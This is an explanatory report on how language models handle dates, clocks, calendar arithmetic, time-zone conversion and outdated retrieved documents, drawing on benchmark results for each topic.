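Here "split" is 1 if the tokenizer breaks up a year, month or day, and "delimiter" is 1 if it loses a separator such as a slash. N is the number of pieces, and N_b is the number in the reference version. θ is 0 if the two versions consist of the same pieces and 1 if they have none in common. For "20250312", both versions have three pieces and one of the three matches, so θ is 2/3 and F is 0.10 + 0.30 × 2/3, or 0.30.

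Tokenizers differ a good deal, as they do on "10271606", which stands for October 27, 1606:

| Tokenizer | Pieces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10, 27, 1606 | 0 |
| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3, GPT-4o | 102, 716, 06 | 0.40 |
| Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek | Eight single digits | 0.55 |
| Phi 3.5, Llama 2 | A marker and eight single digits | 0.60 |

The ratio is a rough measure. The formula gives eight single digits a score of 0.65, but the paper prints 0.55. The ratio also ranks single digits as worse than "102, 716, 06", although single digits never mix the month with the year and may make arithmetic easier. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that possible advantage and describe the ratio as "not rigorously evaluated".

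They then tested models on questions that depend on a date, such as which team a soccer player belonged to on a certain day. Models whose tokenizers fragmented the dates more tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.61 across six models and four historical periods. (A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 would be no relationship.) GPT-4o-mini got 71.2% right when the date was written with slashes and 61.2% when the same date was written without separators.

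The result with slashes is better evidence of the tokenizer's effect than the comparison between periods, because only the date format changed. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 70.5% for dates from 2010 to 2025 and 58.2% for later ones, but later dates are also much rarer in the training data, which could lower accuracy even if the tokenizer kept every date whole.

Splitting dates into pieces doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to date arithmetic. The smallest model, a Qwen with half a billion parameters, was right 89% of the time at judging whether two differently written dates were the same, but only 31% of the time on arithmetic. Part of that gap arises because yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. GPT-4o-mini still scored only 57% on arithmetic, compared with 96% on matching dates.

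### How models put the pieces back together

A model that matches "20251403" with "March 14th 2025" must have recombined the fragments. To find out where this happens, Bhatia and colleagues gave four Qwen2.5 models pairs of dates in different formats. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers each layer computes and looked for the first layer at which the classifier could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones at least 80% of the time.

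| Model size (parameters) | Dates from 1600–2010 or 2025–2599 | Dates from 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Layer 12 (50% of the way through) | Never |
| 1.5 billion | Layer 15 (54%) | Layer 16 (57%) |
| 3 billion | Layer 8 (22%) | Layer 21 (58%) |
| 7 billion | Layer 4 (14%) | Layer 17 (61%) |

For past and future dates, the information appeared much earlier in the two larger models than in the two smaller ones. For dates near the present, the three largest models needed about the same share of their layers. The researchers suggest that recombining the "20" at the start of recent years takes extra processing.

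The way the dates were chosen may be a simpler explanation. The different dates in each pair came at random from the whole period. Two random dates from a span of 400 years usually belong to different centuries, so the classifier can separate them using only an approximate year. Two dates from 2010 to 2025 always share the first two digits of the year and may differ only in the day, so separating them can require the complete date. If so, the larger models quickly form an approximate date, and every model takes longer to form an exact one.

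Bhatia and colleagues traced how a Llama 3 model assembled the fragments of "03122025" to judge whether it was a valid date. The fragments became active in an order a person wouldn't use: "25", "220", "031", just before the answer "yes". Across 100 dates, the order varied with the format. Their tracing method is untested, and the largest open model in the study has 14 billion parameters, so frontier models may work differently.

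### Date sums in five languages

English dates are very common in training data, which may be why models cope when a tokenizer splits them into pieces. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this with MultiTempBench in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and wrote the dates in four formats per language, for a total of 15,000 examples. Some formats use the Islamic (Hijri) or Chinese lunar calendar. A third of the questions test date arithmetic, and the others ask about time zones or which event came first.

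Hausa, a major West African language, is the hardest case. The researchers' source of web text has 300 gigabytes of English and 0.3 gigabytes of Hausa. One tokenizer keeps "October" whole but splits the Hausa "Oktoba" into "O", "kt" and "oba".

They evaluated 20 models and compared the effect of fragmentation, using a version of the ratio refitted to human judgments, with that of a property they call temporal linearity. To measure it, they collected the numbers that a model computes for dates in each year from 1990 to 2024. They then looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that gives back the year. If one exists, the years lie in order along a line inside the model, much like marks on a ruler. The score is

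R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average year)

An R² of 1 means the weighted sum recovers every year exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the middle year, 2007. A typical miss of three years gives an R² of about 0.91. The researchers did the same for months and days.

| Language | Fragmentation and accuracy on date sums | Linearity and accuracy on all tasks |
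|---|---|---|
| English | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | Weak | 0.75 |
| German | Weak | 0.44 |
| Arabic | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | −0.97 | 0.10 |

In Hausa, accuracy on date arithmetic falls almost consistently as fragmentation increases, but in English fragmentation hardly matters, and the models that represent years in the most orderly way tend to do best. Representing years along an ordered line would help with arithmetic, since adding five years could then mean moving a fixed distance along it. But the researchers didn't test whether altering the line changed the answers, so better models may just have both more orderly representations and better arithmetic.

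The near-perfect Hausa figure also needs some caution. Gemma 3's tokenizer fragments ordinary Hausa dates as badly as any in the comparison, yet the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 46.3% right in Hausa across the three tasks, the best score among the open models listed. A Qwen 3 model of the same size, with almost the same fragmentation, got 9%. Training on more Hausa text could make up for a poor tokenizer.

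The absolute scores are a poor guide to how an assistant would do in practice. The models had to give a final answer without any written reasoning. GPT-4o scored 54.3% in English and 71.3% in Arabic, a gap that is hard to explain by its knowledge of the two languages. Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters averaged 16.8%, far below the 41.5% of the version with 4 billion. Results like these may have more to do with how models respond to an instruction to answer immediately, or with the grading, which GPT-4o did. It agreed with the majority of human judges on 87% of a sample.

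### Clocks and calendars in pictures

Sometimes the date or time is in an image. For example, a customer may send an assistant a photo of a sign on a pharmacy door with clock hands that show when the shop reopens.

In March 2025, the University of Edinburgh (2025) reported that Rohit Saxena, Aryo Gema and Pasquale Minervini had tested AI models on pictures of clocks and yearly calendars. Even the best models read the clock hands correctly less than a quarter of the time. They did worse with Roman numerals and stylized hands, and removing the second hand didn't help. On calendars, the best model got a fifth of the date calculations wrong.

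Clock reading has improved a lot since then. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) tracks scores on ClockBench, a set of 180 clock faces that Alek Safar released in September 2025. The best model at launch read 13.3% of them correctly, compared with 89.1% for five people. By April 2026, the best score was 50.6% (Agarwal, 2026, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*). By mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max had reached 66.7%, and the human score was 90.7%. ClockBench has no calendars, so it doesn't update the Edinburgh result on calendar reading.

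At launch, the best model's median error was one hour, compared with three minutes for people. An error of about an hour is what one would expect from a model that misjudges the hour hand. The newsletter article *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touches the labels, but that accuracy drops sharply when the tip stops short, as an hour hand's does, and the model has to extend the line to the numbers.

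Confusing the hour and minute hands produces even larger errors. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a clock drawn by a person taking a cognitive test, with one hand at 12 and a slightly longer one at 4. The correct reading is 12:20, but the model gave 4:00. The researchers class the drawing as ambiguous because the hands are so similar. On a real clock, the angles would settle it, because the hour hand is 10 degrees past the 12 at 12:20, while the minute hand points straight at the 12 at 4:00. A model that has trouble judging the direction of a short line could easily miss that difference.

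Having models reason in writing has not reliably helped. A model that misreads the hour hand can reason correctly from there and still give the wrong time. On an earlier leaderboard from ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, which reasons at length, scored 11.1%. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its "Thinking" version.

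The same weakness appears in tasks other than reading clocks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs in a picture. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

### Answering at once, reasoning and running code

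Written reasoning is better suited to date sums in text. A model that answers the 90-day question immediately has to do all the subtractions before it writes the first part of the date. If it writes "90 − 25 = 65" first, the 65 is in the context, and the next step is a single subtraction. The model can still get the date wrong if it uses the wrong length for a month.

A program avoids the subtractions. In Python, the calculation is `date(2026, 12, 6) + timedelta(days=90)`, which returns March 6, 2027. The model only has to copy the start date and the number of days correctly.

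*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) compared reasoning with code on harder date questions, which combine a short sum with a conversion between calendars. A question might give today's date in the Persian calendar and ask for the ordinary (Gregorian) date ten days later. The test has 37,380 questions with starting dates from 1960 to 2060.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Six models, with short written reasoning | 34.5% |
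| GPT-4o with web search | 43.7% |
| OpenAI's o1, with long written reasoning | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o writing code | 95.3% |

Search improved GPT-4o's accuracy on future dates by less than one percentage point. o1 reasoned at much greater length than the code-writing system but still got two in five questions wrong. The code-writing system made few errors, and most of them came from programs that failed to run or contained small bugs.

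The comparison somewhat favors the code system, because Miao and colleagues gave it the same calendar converter they had used to produce the correct answers. Some of the questions were also yes-or-no questions to which the answer was always yes, so a model that tended to agree would have gained points. Still, GPT-4o did far better with the converter than a newer model did by reasoning, and it did not need to know the Persian calendar to do so.

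For an ordinary sum within one calendar, the advantage of code over reasoning is probably much smaller today, because o1 dates from 2024 and three subtractions are easier than a calendar conversion. The remaining problem may be consistency. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* got 96% to 98% of its simple questions right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every closely related version of a question. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, so these figures overstate how often models get simple questions wrong in general. Still, one correct date in a demonstration is weak evidence that a model is reliable, whereas a tested program gives the same result every time for the same input.

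### Why a model with a calculator may not use it

A model can begin its reply with a tool call or an answer, and it usually produces whichever is more likely given the text so far. "What date is 10,000 days before May 4, 2025?" has no familiar answer, so a model trained to use tools will probably write code. People often treat 90 days as three months, so a model asked for the date ninety days after December 6 can easily answer "March 6" without calling a tool.

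The results on calendar conversion suggest that models rely on familiar dates. Most of the models that Miao and colleagues tested did better on festivals such as Christmas and the Persian New Year than on other dates. They also did worse on future dates than on past ones, although the rules of most calendars are the same in 2060 as in 1960. Both patterns are more likely in a model that partly remembers published conversions than in one that applies the rules, since people write a lot about the dates of festivals and little about ordinary days decades in the future.

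An assistant can also commit to an answer before calculating anything, as ChatGPT and Claude did when they first denied that 2027 was next year. A short reply to a date question may end before the assistant corrects itself.

Miao and colleagues described the converter to GPT-4o, showed it examples, and had it write a program for every question. The 95.3% for code therefore measures how well the model uses a tool when the developer has already decided that it should, not whether models overcome these habits unprompted.

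A developer can make the same decision in a product. In a shop's returns assistant, the model could extract the purchase date and the length of the return period, and ordinary code could calculate the deadline. Including the weekday in the date line, as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 4.6, means the model doesn't have to calculate it.

Code can't repair a wrong input, though. If the model reads a British customer's "6/12/2026" as June 12, the program will count 90 days correctly but return September 10, 2026, almost six months too early. The customer can at least catch such a mistake if the reply states the start date and the counting rule, as in "90 days after December 6, 2026, not counting that day, is Saturday, March 6, 2027".

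## Converting between time zones

Converting 3 p.m. in London to New York time requires knowing the clock rules set by two governments, whereas counting 90 days requires only the calendar's fixed rules. A model can therefore subtract correctly and still give the wrong hour if it has the clock rules wrong.

Suppose a user in London asks an assistant when a colleague in New York should join a 15:00 call on March 17, 2026. London is usually five hours ahead, so the assistant answers "10:00", and the colleague joins an hour early. The right answer is 11:00, because American clocks go forward on March 8 that year and British clocks on March 29, so the difference is only four hours for the three weeks in between.

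The mistake does more harm when the assistant converts New York time to London time. If the colleague proposes 10:00 in New York and the assistant tells the user that this is 15:00 in London, the user misses the call, which starts at 14:00 London time.

### Offsets that depend on the date

To convert a time, subtract the first place's UTC offset, which gives UTC, and then add the second place's offset:

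time in New York = time in London − London's offset + New York's offset

On March 17, the calculation is 15 − 0 + (−4) = 11. Both offsets change during the year because both places move their clocks forward an hour in spring and back in autumn for daylight saving time.

| Date in 2026 | London | New York | 15:00 in London is |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | UTC+0 | UTC−5 | 10:00 |
| March 17 | UTC+0 | UTC−4 | 11:00 |
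| April 14 | UTC+1 | UTC−4 | 10:00 |
| October 27 | UTC+0 | UTC−4 | 11:00 |

The usual five-hour difference between London and New York is wrong for only four weeks of the year, three in March and one in late October. A developer who tests the assistant on a random date will therefore probably see a correct answer. The model is also likely to be confident, since people have written "five hours" far more often than "four hours". The difference varies more for some other pairs of cities. London and Sydney can be nine, ten or eleven hours apart, because they have summer, and therefore daylight saving time, at opposite times of the year.

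### Missing hours, repeated hours and quarter hours

Clocks skip an hour when they go forward. In New York on March 8, 2026, the minute after 1:59 a.m. was 3:00 a.m., so an assistant that agreed to call someone at 2:30 a.m. had agreed to a time that didn't exist. When clocks go back, an hour happens twice. On November 1, 2026, New York had one 1:30 a.m. at UTC−4 and another an hour later at UTC−5, so someone who worked from midnight to 6 a.m. worked seven hours.

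UTC offsets aren't always whole hours. Kathmandu is at UTC+05:45, so 15:00 UTC is 20:45 there, and a model that rounds the offset to six hours will output 21:00.

Near the international date line, an answer can have the right clock time but the wrong day. Honolulu is at UTC−10 and Kiritimati, an island in the Pacific, is at UTC+14, so when it is noon on Monday in Honolulu, it is noon on Tuesday in Kiritimati. Their positions on a map don't suggest a different date, because Kiritimati lies almost due south of Honolulu. Kiribati, the country Kiritimati belongs to, moved it across the date line in the 1990s so that all the country's islands would share a date.

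### Governments change the rules

At 9 a.m. in Seattle on December 5, 2026, it is 10 a.m. in Vancouver, British Columbia. A year earlier, it would have been 9 a.m. in both cities. *Permanent Daylight Saving Time means major changes in Canada* (Mersereau, 2026) lists the places that stopped changing their clocks in 2026: British Columbia, Alberta, Manitoba, the Northwest Territories and parts of northwestern Ontario. Vancouver is now two hours behind Toronto in winter and three in summer.

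British Columbia announced its decision in March 2026, so a model with an August 2025 cutoff can't have been trained on news of it. A newer model may have been, but it was also trained on decades of text in which Seattle and Vancouver kept the same time. The error could easily have gone unnoticed over the summer, because clocks in the two cities showed the same time until November 1.

Most software gets time zone rules from the time zone database, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) publishes and updates several times a year. IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026) permanently sets British Columbia to UTC−7. The legal change came on March 9, but the release temporarily dates it to November 1 because widely used software from Unicode could not handle the legal date. The offset is correct either way because the province was already on UTC−7 for the summer. Release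 2026c added changes for Alberta and Morocco, and IANA again expected problems in software that uses the data.

A computer needs the current version of the database to get the time right. OMG! Ubuntu (2026), a site about the Ubuntu operating system, told users in Alberta and Morocco that their clocks would be right as long as they had the 2026c update. Without the update, a program's time for Calgary this December would be an hour slow, even if the program looked it up correctly.

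Time zone abbreviations are unreliable. The IANA database labels Vancouver's new time "MST", while The Canadian Press (2026) reports that British Columbia uses "PCT". Denver is also on MST in winter, but it moves to UTC−6 in summer while Vancouver stays on UTC−7. The database's full names, such as America/Vancouver, identify both the current offset and the rules for the rest of the year.

### Knowing an offset and failing to use it

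A model could get a conversion wrong because it never learned the offsets, because it applied the wrong one for the date, or because it subtracted badly. Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, designed an experiment that separates these. They wrote 332,928 prompts about 289 cities in 37 time zones, with dates in 2023, and gave them to eight open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. Each prompt states the date, the time and a city, and then asks one of four questions. The best model was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters:

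| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| What time is it now in the same city? | Almost 100% |
| What time will it be there in a few hours? | Almost 100% |
| What time is it now in another city? | 56.1% |
| What time will it be in another city in a few hours? | 33.4% |

The paper's introduction gives 25.4% for the last question, which conflicts with its results. This model almost never makes a mistake when it only has to add a few hours, yet its accuracy was another 23 percentage points lower when it had to add them to a conversion. Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters scored only 18.0% and 9.4% on the two conversion questions.

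One of the researchers then manually reviewed 200 of Llama 3's wrong answers to the hardest question. In 48.2% of them, the model had used a wrong offset for at least one city. In 25.3%, it had mishandled daylight saving time. In another 22.3%, it had both offsets right but miscalculated the difference.

Missing offsets only partly explain the first group. When Holtermann and colleagues asked the model for each city's offset alone, it was right for 90% of the cities. If its errors were spread at random, it would have both offsets right for about 81% of pairs, well above the 56.1% it got right. Much of the knowledge was in the weights, but the model failed to use it when the question also required something else.

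Adding both time zones to the prompt raised Llama 3's accuracy on the hardest question from 33.4% to 76.3%, and Qwen2's to 53%. Most of the improvement was for cities whose offset the model could already state when asked. A developer can have the assistant look up both offsets before converting a time, though Llama 3 still got about a quarter of the answers wrong with both time zones in the prompt.

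Holtermann and colleagues expected the models to do better on Western countries but found no such pattern. Llama 3 did best on Africa, South America and the area around Russia, and worse on North America and Oceania. They found no clear link to income or population either. Daylight saving time may be part of the reason, since most of Africa and South America and all of Russia don't change their clocks, so a single offset is right all year. Familiarity with the place also seemed to matter, as Llama 3 was right about 54% of the time for pairs of cities whose names were easy for it to predict, and about 30% for the hardest pairs.

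### The right format around the wrong time

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) singles out skipped and repeated hours, which *Around the World in 24 Hours* did not do. Its test, CivilTime-Bench, also covers offsets like Kathmandu's, the date line and working-day calculations. The test has 10,000 computer-generated questions and another 500 in the style of real requests about meetings, billing cutoffs and system logs. GPT-5 Pro wrote the 500, and three people checked them.

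An answer has to take one of five forms:

- the word "ABSTAIN", if no valid time exists under the rule stated in the question
- a date or a numbered week
- a single time with its UTC offset
- a pair of times, for an hour that happens twice
- an interval with a start and an end

A model can use the first form to mark 2:30 a.m. on March 8 as nonexistent in New York, and the fourth to give both versions of 1:30 a.m. on November 1. An answer that is one minute out counts as wrong. The test of repeated hours is weaker than the number of questions suggests, because 964 of the 1,134 questions about ambiguous times in the computer-generated set have an answer key that gives the same time twice, which the scoring program treats as a single time.

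The researchers first asked the 500 realistic questions with minimal instructions, then added a description of the five forms and the conventions for handling time.

| Model | Correct, minimal instructions | Correct, with format rules | Valid format, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2% | 73.0% | 95.6% → 95.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 57.8% | 63.0% | 96.8% → 99.4% |
| Phi-4 | 28.0% | 45.0% | 54.0% → 100% |
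| Mistral-7B | 17.0% | 20.8% | 56.2% → 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.0% | 30.2% | 56.8% → 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 13.2% | 29.4% → 64.2% |

(A seventh model, a version of Llama without post-training, mostly repeated the question when given minimal instructions.)

The format rules helped some models, partly because correct answers in an unreadable format had counted as wrong. But the rules improved the format much more than the answers. All of Gemma's replies became valid, and 70% were still wrong. On the computer-generated questions, Phi-4's valid replies rose from 74.6% to 97.8%, while its correct replies fell from 40.8% to 35.8%.

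In the London call, a model that assumes a five-hour difference would write `2026-03-17T10:00:00-05:00`, with the offset at the end as the rules require. The timestamp is valid, but New York was at −04:00 that day and its clocks showed 11:00. The model still has to select the right offset, because the rules specify only where it goes. The precise format may make things worse for a user by making a guess look like a computer's output.

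Fine-tuning on 60,011 computer-generated examples improved the models' accuracy much more, at least on questions like those in the training data. Mistral scored 81.4% on the computer-generated test but only 45.2% on the realistic questions. Llama scored 86.6% and 39.6%, and Phi-4 scored 74.6% and 36.6%. Phi-4 had scored higher on the realistic questions before fine-tuning, when it was given only the format rules.

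The same programs generated the training examples and the computer-generated test, using fixed wordings and a short list of places and durations. A model can do well on that test by learning which calculation goes with which wording. In a realistic question, it first has to find the relevant time and place in a story about, for example, a late invoice. A difference in answer format explains a small part of the drop, at most 5 points. The answers to the 25 realistic questions about numbered weeks are dates, while the answers to the computer-generated ones are week numbers.

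Another drawback of fine-tuning is that the examples follow the clock rules for 2024 to 2026, and what a model learns from them stays in its weights when a government changes those rules.

### Larger models

All seven models in that experiment are small. The open ones have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the other two are the cheap models in their families. The researchers gave the models no tools and limited most replies to 128 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a conversion.

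For somewhat larger models, the nearest evidence comes from *TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which presents 600 planning problems. In each one, two people discuss a project with three tasks, and the model has to work out the best schedule. Half of the projects take up to a day and involve time zones. The rest take up to a week and depend on dates and weekdays instead.

| Model | One-day projects, with time zones | One-week projects |
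|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning in writing | 50.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1, answering at once | 10.0% | 10.3% |

The gap between the columns suggests that time zones are especially difficult, but the one-day problems also differ in other ways, such as rules about breaks after several hours of work. Ding and colleagues counted each failure against every zone mentioned in the problem, so the errors they found across many zones don't show that a conversion went wrong each time. On the other hand, the speakers name their zones, as in "I'm on AEST", so the model can skip the step that was hardest for Llama 3.

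OpenAI and Google have replaced these models several times since. No published test seems to have compared current large models such as GPT-6 Astra on time-zone questions with and without tools. GPT-4o did far better at converting between calendars by writing code than other models did by reasoning, so tools would probably help with time zones too, but they wouldn't prevent every mistake. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents operate office software by writing code, checks for time-zone confusion among other errors.

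### From a request to an invitation

A time-zone library is ready-made code that applies the database's rules. To see how much it can do, suppose that on Monday, March 9, 2026, a user in London tells a calendar assistant, "Book half an hour with Ben in New York next Tuesday at 3."

*Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes an agent that schedules meetings. The agent extracts the date, subject and length of the meeting from the request, using 30 minutes if no length is given. It then fetches the participants' appointments from Outlook and creates a Zoom meeting unless there is a clash.

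The assistant first has to interpret the request, and the library is no use for that. "Next Tuesday" could mean tomorrow or March 17. "At 3" could mean London time or New York time, and 3 p.m. in New York is 7 p.m. in London. Only the user knows which is meant, so the assistant has to ask or state its assumption.

Ordinary code is poor at reading the dates people write. *PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) tested six date-reading libraries on deliberately messy dates without time zones, such as "Mar.31.2026, 19:34:23 Tue". The best library read 36% of them correctly, while GPT-5 read between 89% and 98%, depending on the wording of the prompt. It therefore makes sense for the model to interpret the request and for code to do the conversion.

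Next, the model has to specify the time zones. If it passes "Europe/London" and "America/New_York", the library finds both offsets for March 17, accounting for daylight saving time, does the subtraction and returns 11:00. But people also call New York time "EST" all year round, and in the database "EST" means UTC−5 in every season. If the assistant passes "EST", the library returns 10:00, the same familiar error, even though the tool call is recorded as successful.

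The converted time then determines which part of Ben's calendar the assistant checks. Suppose he is free at 10:00 but has another meeting at 11:00. An assistant that assumes a five-hour difference checks 10:00 and finds no clash. If it sends the invitation for "10:00, America/New_York", Ben turns up an hour before the user. If it sends `2026-03-17T10:00:00-05:00`, the wrong hour and the wrong UTC offset cancel out, because that timestamp is the same moment as 15:00 in London. Ben's calendar then correctly shows the meeting at 11:00, at the same time as his other one.

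Even when the invitation is correct, the assistant can get a time wrong in its confirmation, such as "I've booked it for 3 p.m. your time, 10 a.m. for Ben." The tool's result is in the context, but the assistant may write a more common phrase instead. Software can prevent this by inserting both times into the confirmation directly.

Developers also need to check how libraries handle clock changes. Python's standard library accepts 2:30 a.m. on March 8 in New York without an error, even though that time doesn't exist, and converting it to UTC and back gives 3:30. On November 1, 1:30 a.m. occurs twice, and the library uses the first unless the program specifies the second. Developers have to write a separate check if they want the assistant to point out that a time doesn't exist or ask which one the user means.

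For a repeating meeting, somebody has to decide which city's clock the meeting follows, because a time zone library can't make that choice. *Deep Personalization* (2026), on assistants that watch what a user is doing and offer help, includes the example of a daily meeting between Singapore, London and Los Angeles from March 2 to March 13. If the team meets at 8 a.m. in Los Angeles, it is 4 p.m. in London and midnight in Singapore in the first week, but 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. in the second, after the American clocks change. Keeping the London time fixed would move the meeting to 9 a.m. in Los Angeles in the second week.

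The same decision can arise for a single meeting when a law changes the local time. Suppose that in May 2026 someone in Calgary booked a call with London for 9 a.m. Calgary time on December 1, which was 16:00 UTC under the rules at the time. Alberta has since stopped changing its clocks, so 16:00 UTC is now 10 a.m. in Calgary. If the calendar stored only the UTC time, the call is now an hour later for the person in Calgary. If it stored "9 a.m., America/Edmonton", using the database's name for Alberta's zone, the call becomes an hour earlier for the person in London once the calendar has the new rules.

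## When the source is out of date

A calendar program that still uses Calgary's old clock rules is relying on a source that was correct when it was released. Web pages go out of date in the same way. An assistant can search for a pharmacy's hours, find a page about the right branch, copy the hours exactly, and still send the user there when it is closed.

A stale document was correct when someone wrote it but no longer applies. Relying on one is a form of grounding failure, in which an assistant's answer doesn't rest on evidence that is about the right thing, correctly read and still valid.

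### Four ways grounding fails

Sometimes the assistant doesn't search at all. VOYGR, a company that sells a place-checking service, put 345 questions about local places to several assistants in February and March 2026 for its *LLM Local Search Benchmark*. It asked Claude, with web search turned off, for the top five yoga studios in one district of Portland. Four of the five studios Claude listed did not exist, although the reply included class prices and instructors' specialties.

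An assistant can also find the wrong page. In July 2026, a Google AI Overview stated that Anna Mae's, a bakery and restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, would close on July 31. CTV News reported that the bakery closing was a different Anna Mae's, in Illinois. According to PPC Land (2026), the Ontario owner had to start an online campaign to stop the rumor. A newer copy of the announcement wouldn't have prevented the error, because the announcement was about another business.

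An assistant can also find the right page and misread it. Travel Weekly's *Is AI coming for tour operator and travel advisor jobs?* describes the head of a tour company who was left stranded on a ski trip to Japan after ChatGPT, which had planned the trip, misread a bus schedule. Timetables are easy to misread, since a column may apply only on Sundays and a footnote may cancel a bus in winter.

An assistant can use a document correctly and still be wrong if the document is out of date. Map Observer's *Fixing Google AI Overviews Business Hours Errors* (2026) reports that AI Overviews often show old hours even for businesses with a verified Google profile. Map Observer is a trade site for people who manage such profiles, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

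Developers can usually distinguish these failures by checking the record of tool calls, which shows whether the assistant searched and what text it received. Outsiders see only the answer, and several well-known cases remain unexplained. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1635* (2026) describes a couple who used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike on Mount Misen in Japan. ChatGPT reportedly told them the last ropeway left at 5:30 p.m., but it had already closed when they reached the summit. ChatGPT may have found a timetable for another season, misread the current one, or made the time up. Falson (2026), in *From wrong hours to dangerous hikes*, lists made-up opening hours among the risks of planning a vacation with AI.

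An error about a bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, is just as hard to classify. News 5 Cleveland reported that an AI Overview listed the shop as permanently closed at number 4041 on its street, when it was open at 4081. According to Cleveland Magazine (2026), the false answer kept at least one customer away. The wrong street number could have come from an old listing or a neighboring business.

### Which facts go stale

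Assistants are especially likely to give outdated answers about opening hours, timetables, prices, office-holders and deadlines because these change. The answer to "When is my tax return due?" changes each year, but last year's page still looks like a perfect match for the question. A page about the date of a peace treaty doesn't have this problem because the date is fixed.

Outdated information stays online after the facts change. A pharmacy that shortens its Saturday hours can update its own website, but not the directories and blogs that copied the old hours. For years after a city elects a new mayor, more pages may name the previous mayor than the new one.

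Few of these pages include an end date. A shop that posts "Saturday: 9 to 8" usually doesn't know when it will change its hours, so nothing in the text shows when it is out of date.

Search engines don't necessarily solve this, because old and new versions of a page can match a question equally well. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Wikipedia articles whose facts changed between monthly copies in 2024. When the search ranking ignored dates, the top five results included an outdated version for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. The problem is probably less extreme on the open web, because the old pages in the test were nearly identical to the new ones. Still, according to ASIS International, a European Broadcasting Union audit of AI assistants' answers about news found that outdated information was among the major accuracy problems.

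### An old document against a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested whether assistants ignore an old document when they already know the right answer. It used 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* decision, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

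Each model first answered the questions without a document. The researchers then gave it an outdated one and looked only at the questions it had got right before. They called an answer "poisoned" if it was no longer correct, although nobody had tampered with the documents, which gave the year and the advice that was official at the time.

The instructions made a large difference. In one experiment on medical questions, the researchers varied whether they labeled the document "most current" in the prompt and whether they told the model to follow the document when it conflicted with prior knowledge. The figures show the share of correct answers that the outdated document overturned.

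| Prompt | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Document and its year only | 37% | 30% |
| Labeled "most current" | 61% | 34% |
| Told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| Labeled "most current" and told to follow it | 76% | 66% |

The top row best shows the effect of an old document by itself, because a model told to follow the document is partly just following that instruction when it gives the old answer. But developers have a good reason to write such instructions, since they want new documents to override the model's old knowledge.

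With the same instruction, up-to-date documents corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers that the models had got wrong on their own, and never made a correct answer wrong. The models therefore used documents readily, whether or not the advice still applied.

Larger models were no safer in medicine. With the "most current" label and the instruction to follow the document, Ahmed and colleagues found these rates across the four subjects:

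| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Outdated documents also misled GPT-5.5, even though it answered at least 92% of the questions in each subject correctly without documents. In medicine, it lost 74 of its 83 correct answers when given an outdated document. In the other subjects it lost 16 of 79, though the samples were small. The paper does not name the instruction used in this test, but it was probably the instruction to follow the document, which the researchers describe as common to their experiments on the models' answers.

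Most poisoned answers were outright wrong, but some were not confident errors, because the researchers also counted unclear replies. In one group of 35 failures, the smaller Llama gave the old advice 32 times.

### The same document on two dates

The outdated and up-to-date documents gave different advice, so the models might have responded to something in the advice other than its age. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues used 50 cases where official sources showed when the old advice stopped applying. They kept the document, the question, the two possible answers and the instructions the same, and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The old advice still applied on one date and had expired by the other.

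A model that uses the dates properly gives the old answer on the earlier date and the new answer on the later one. The researchers subtracted the share of old answers after the change from the share before it, so a perfect model has a gap of 100 percentage points. A model that gives the old answer in 45 of 50 cases before the change and 39 of 50 after it has a gap of 12 points.

They tried three versions of the prompt. One gave only the document's date and the current date. The other two also gave the date when the advice stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

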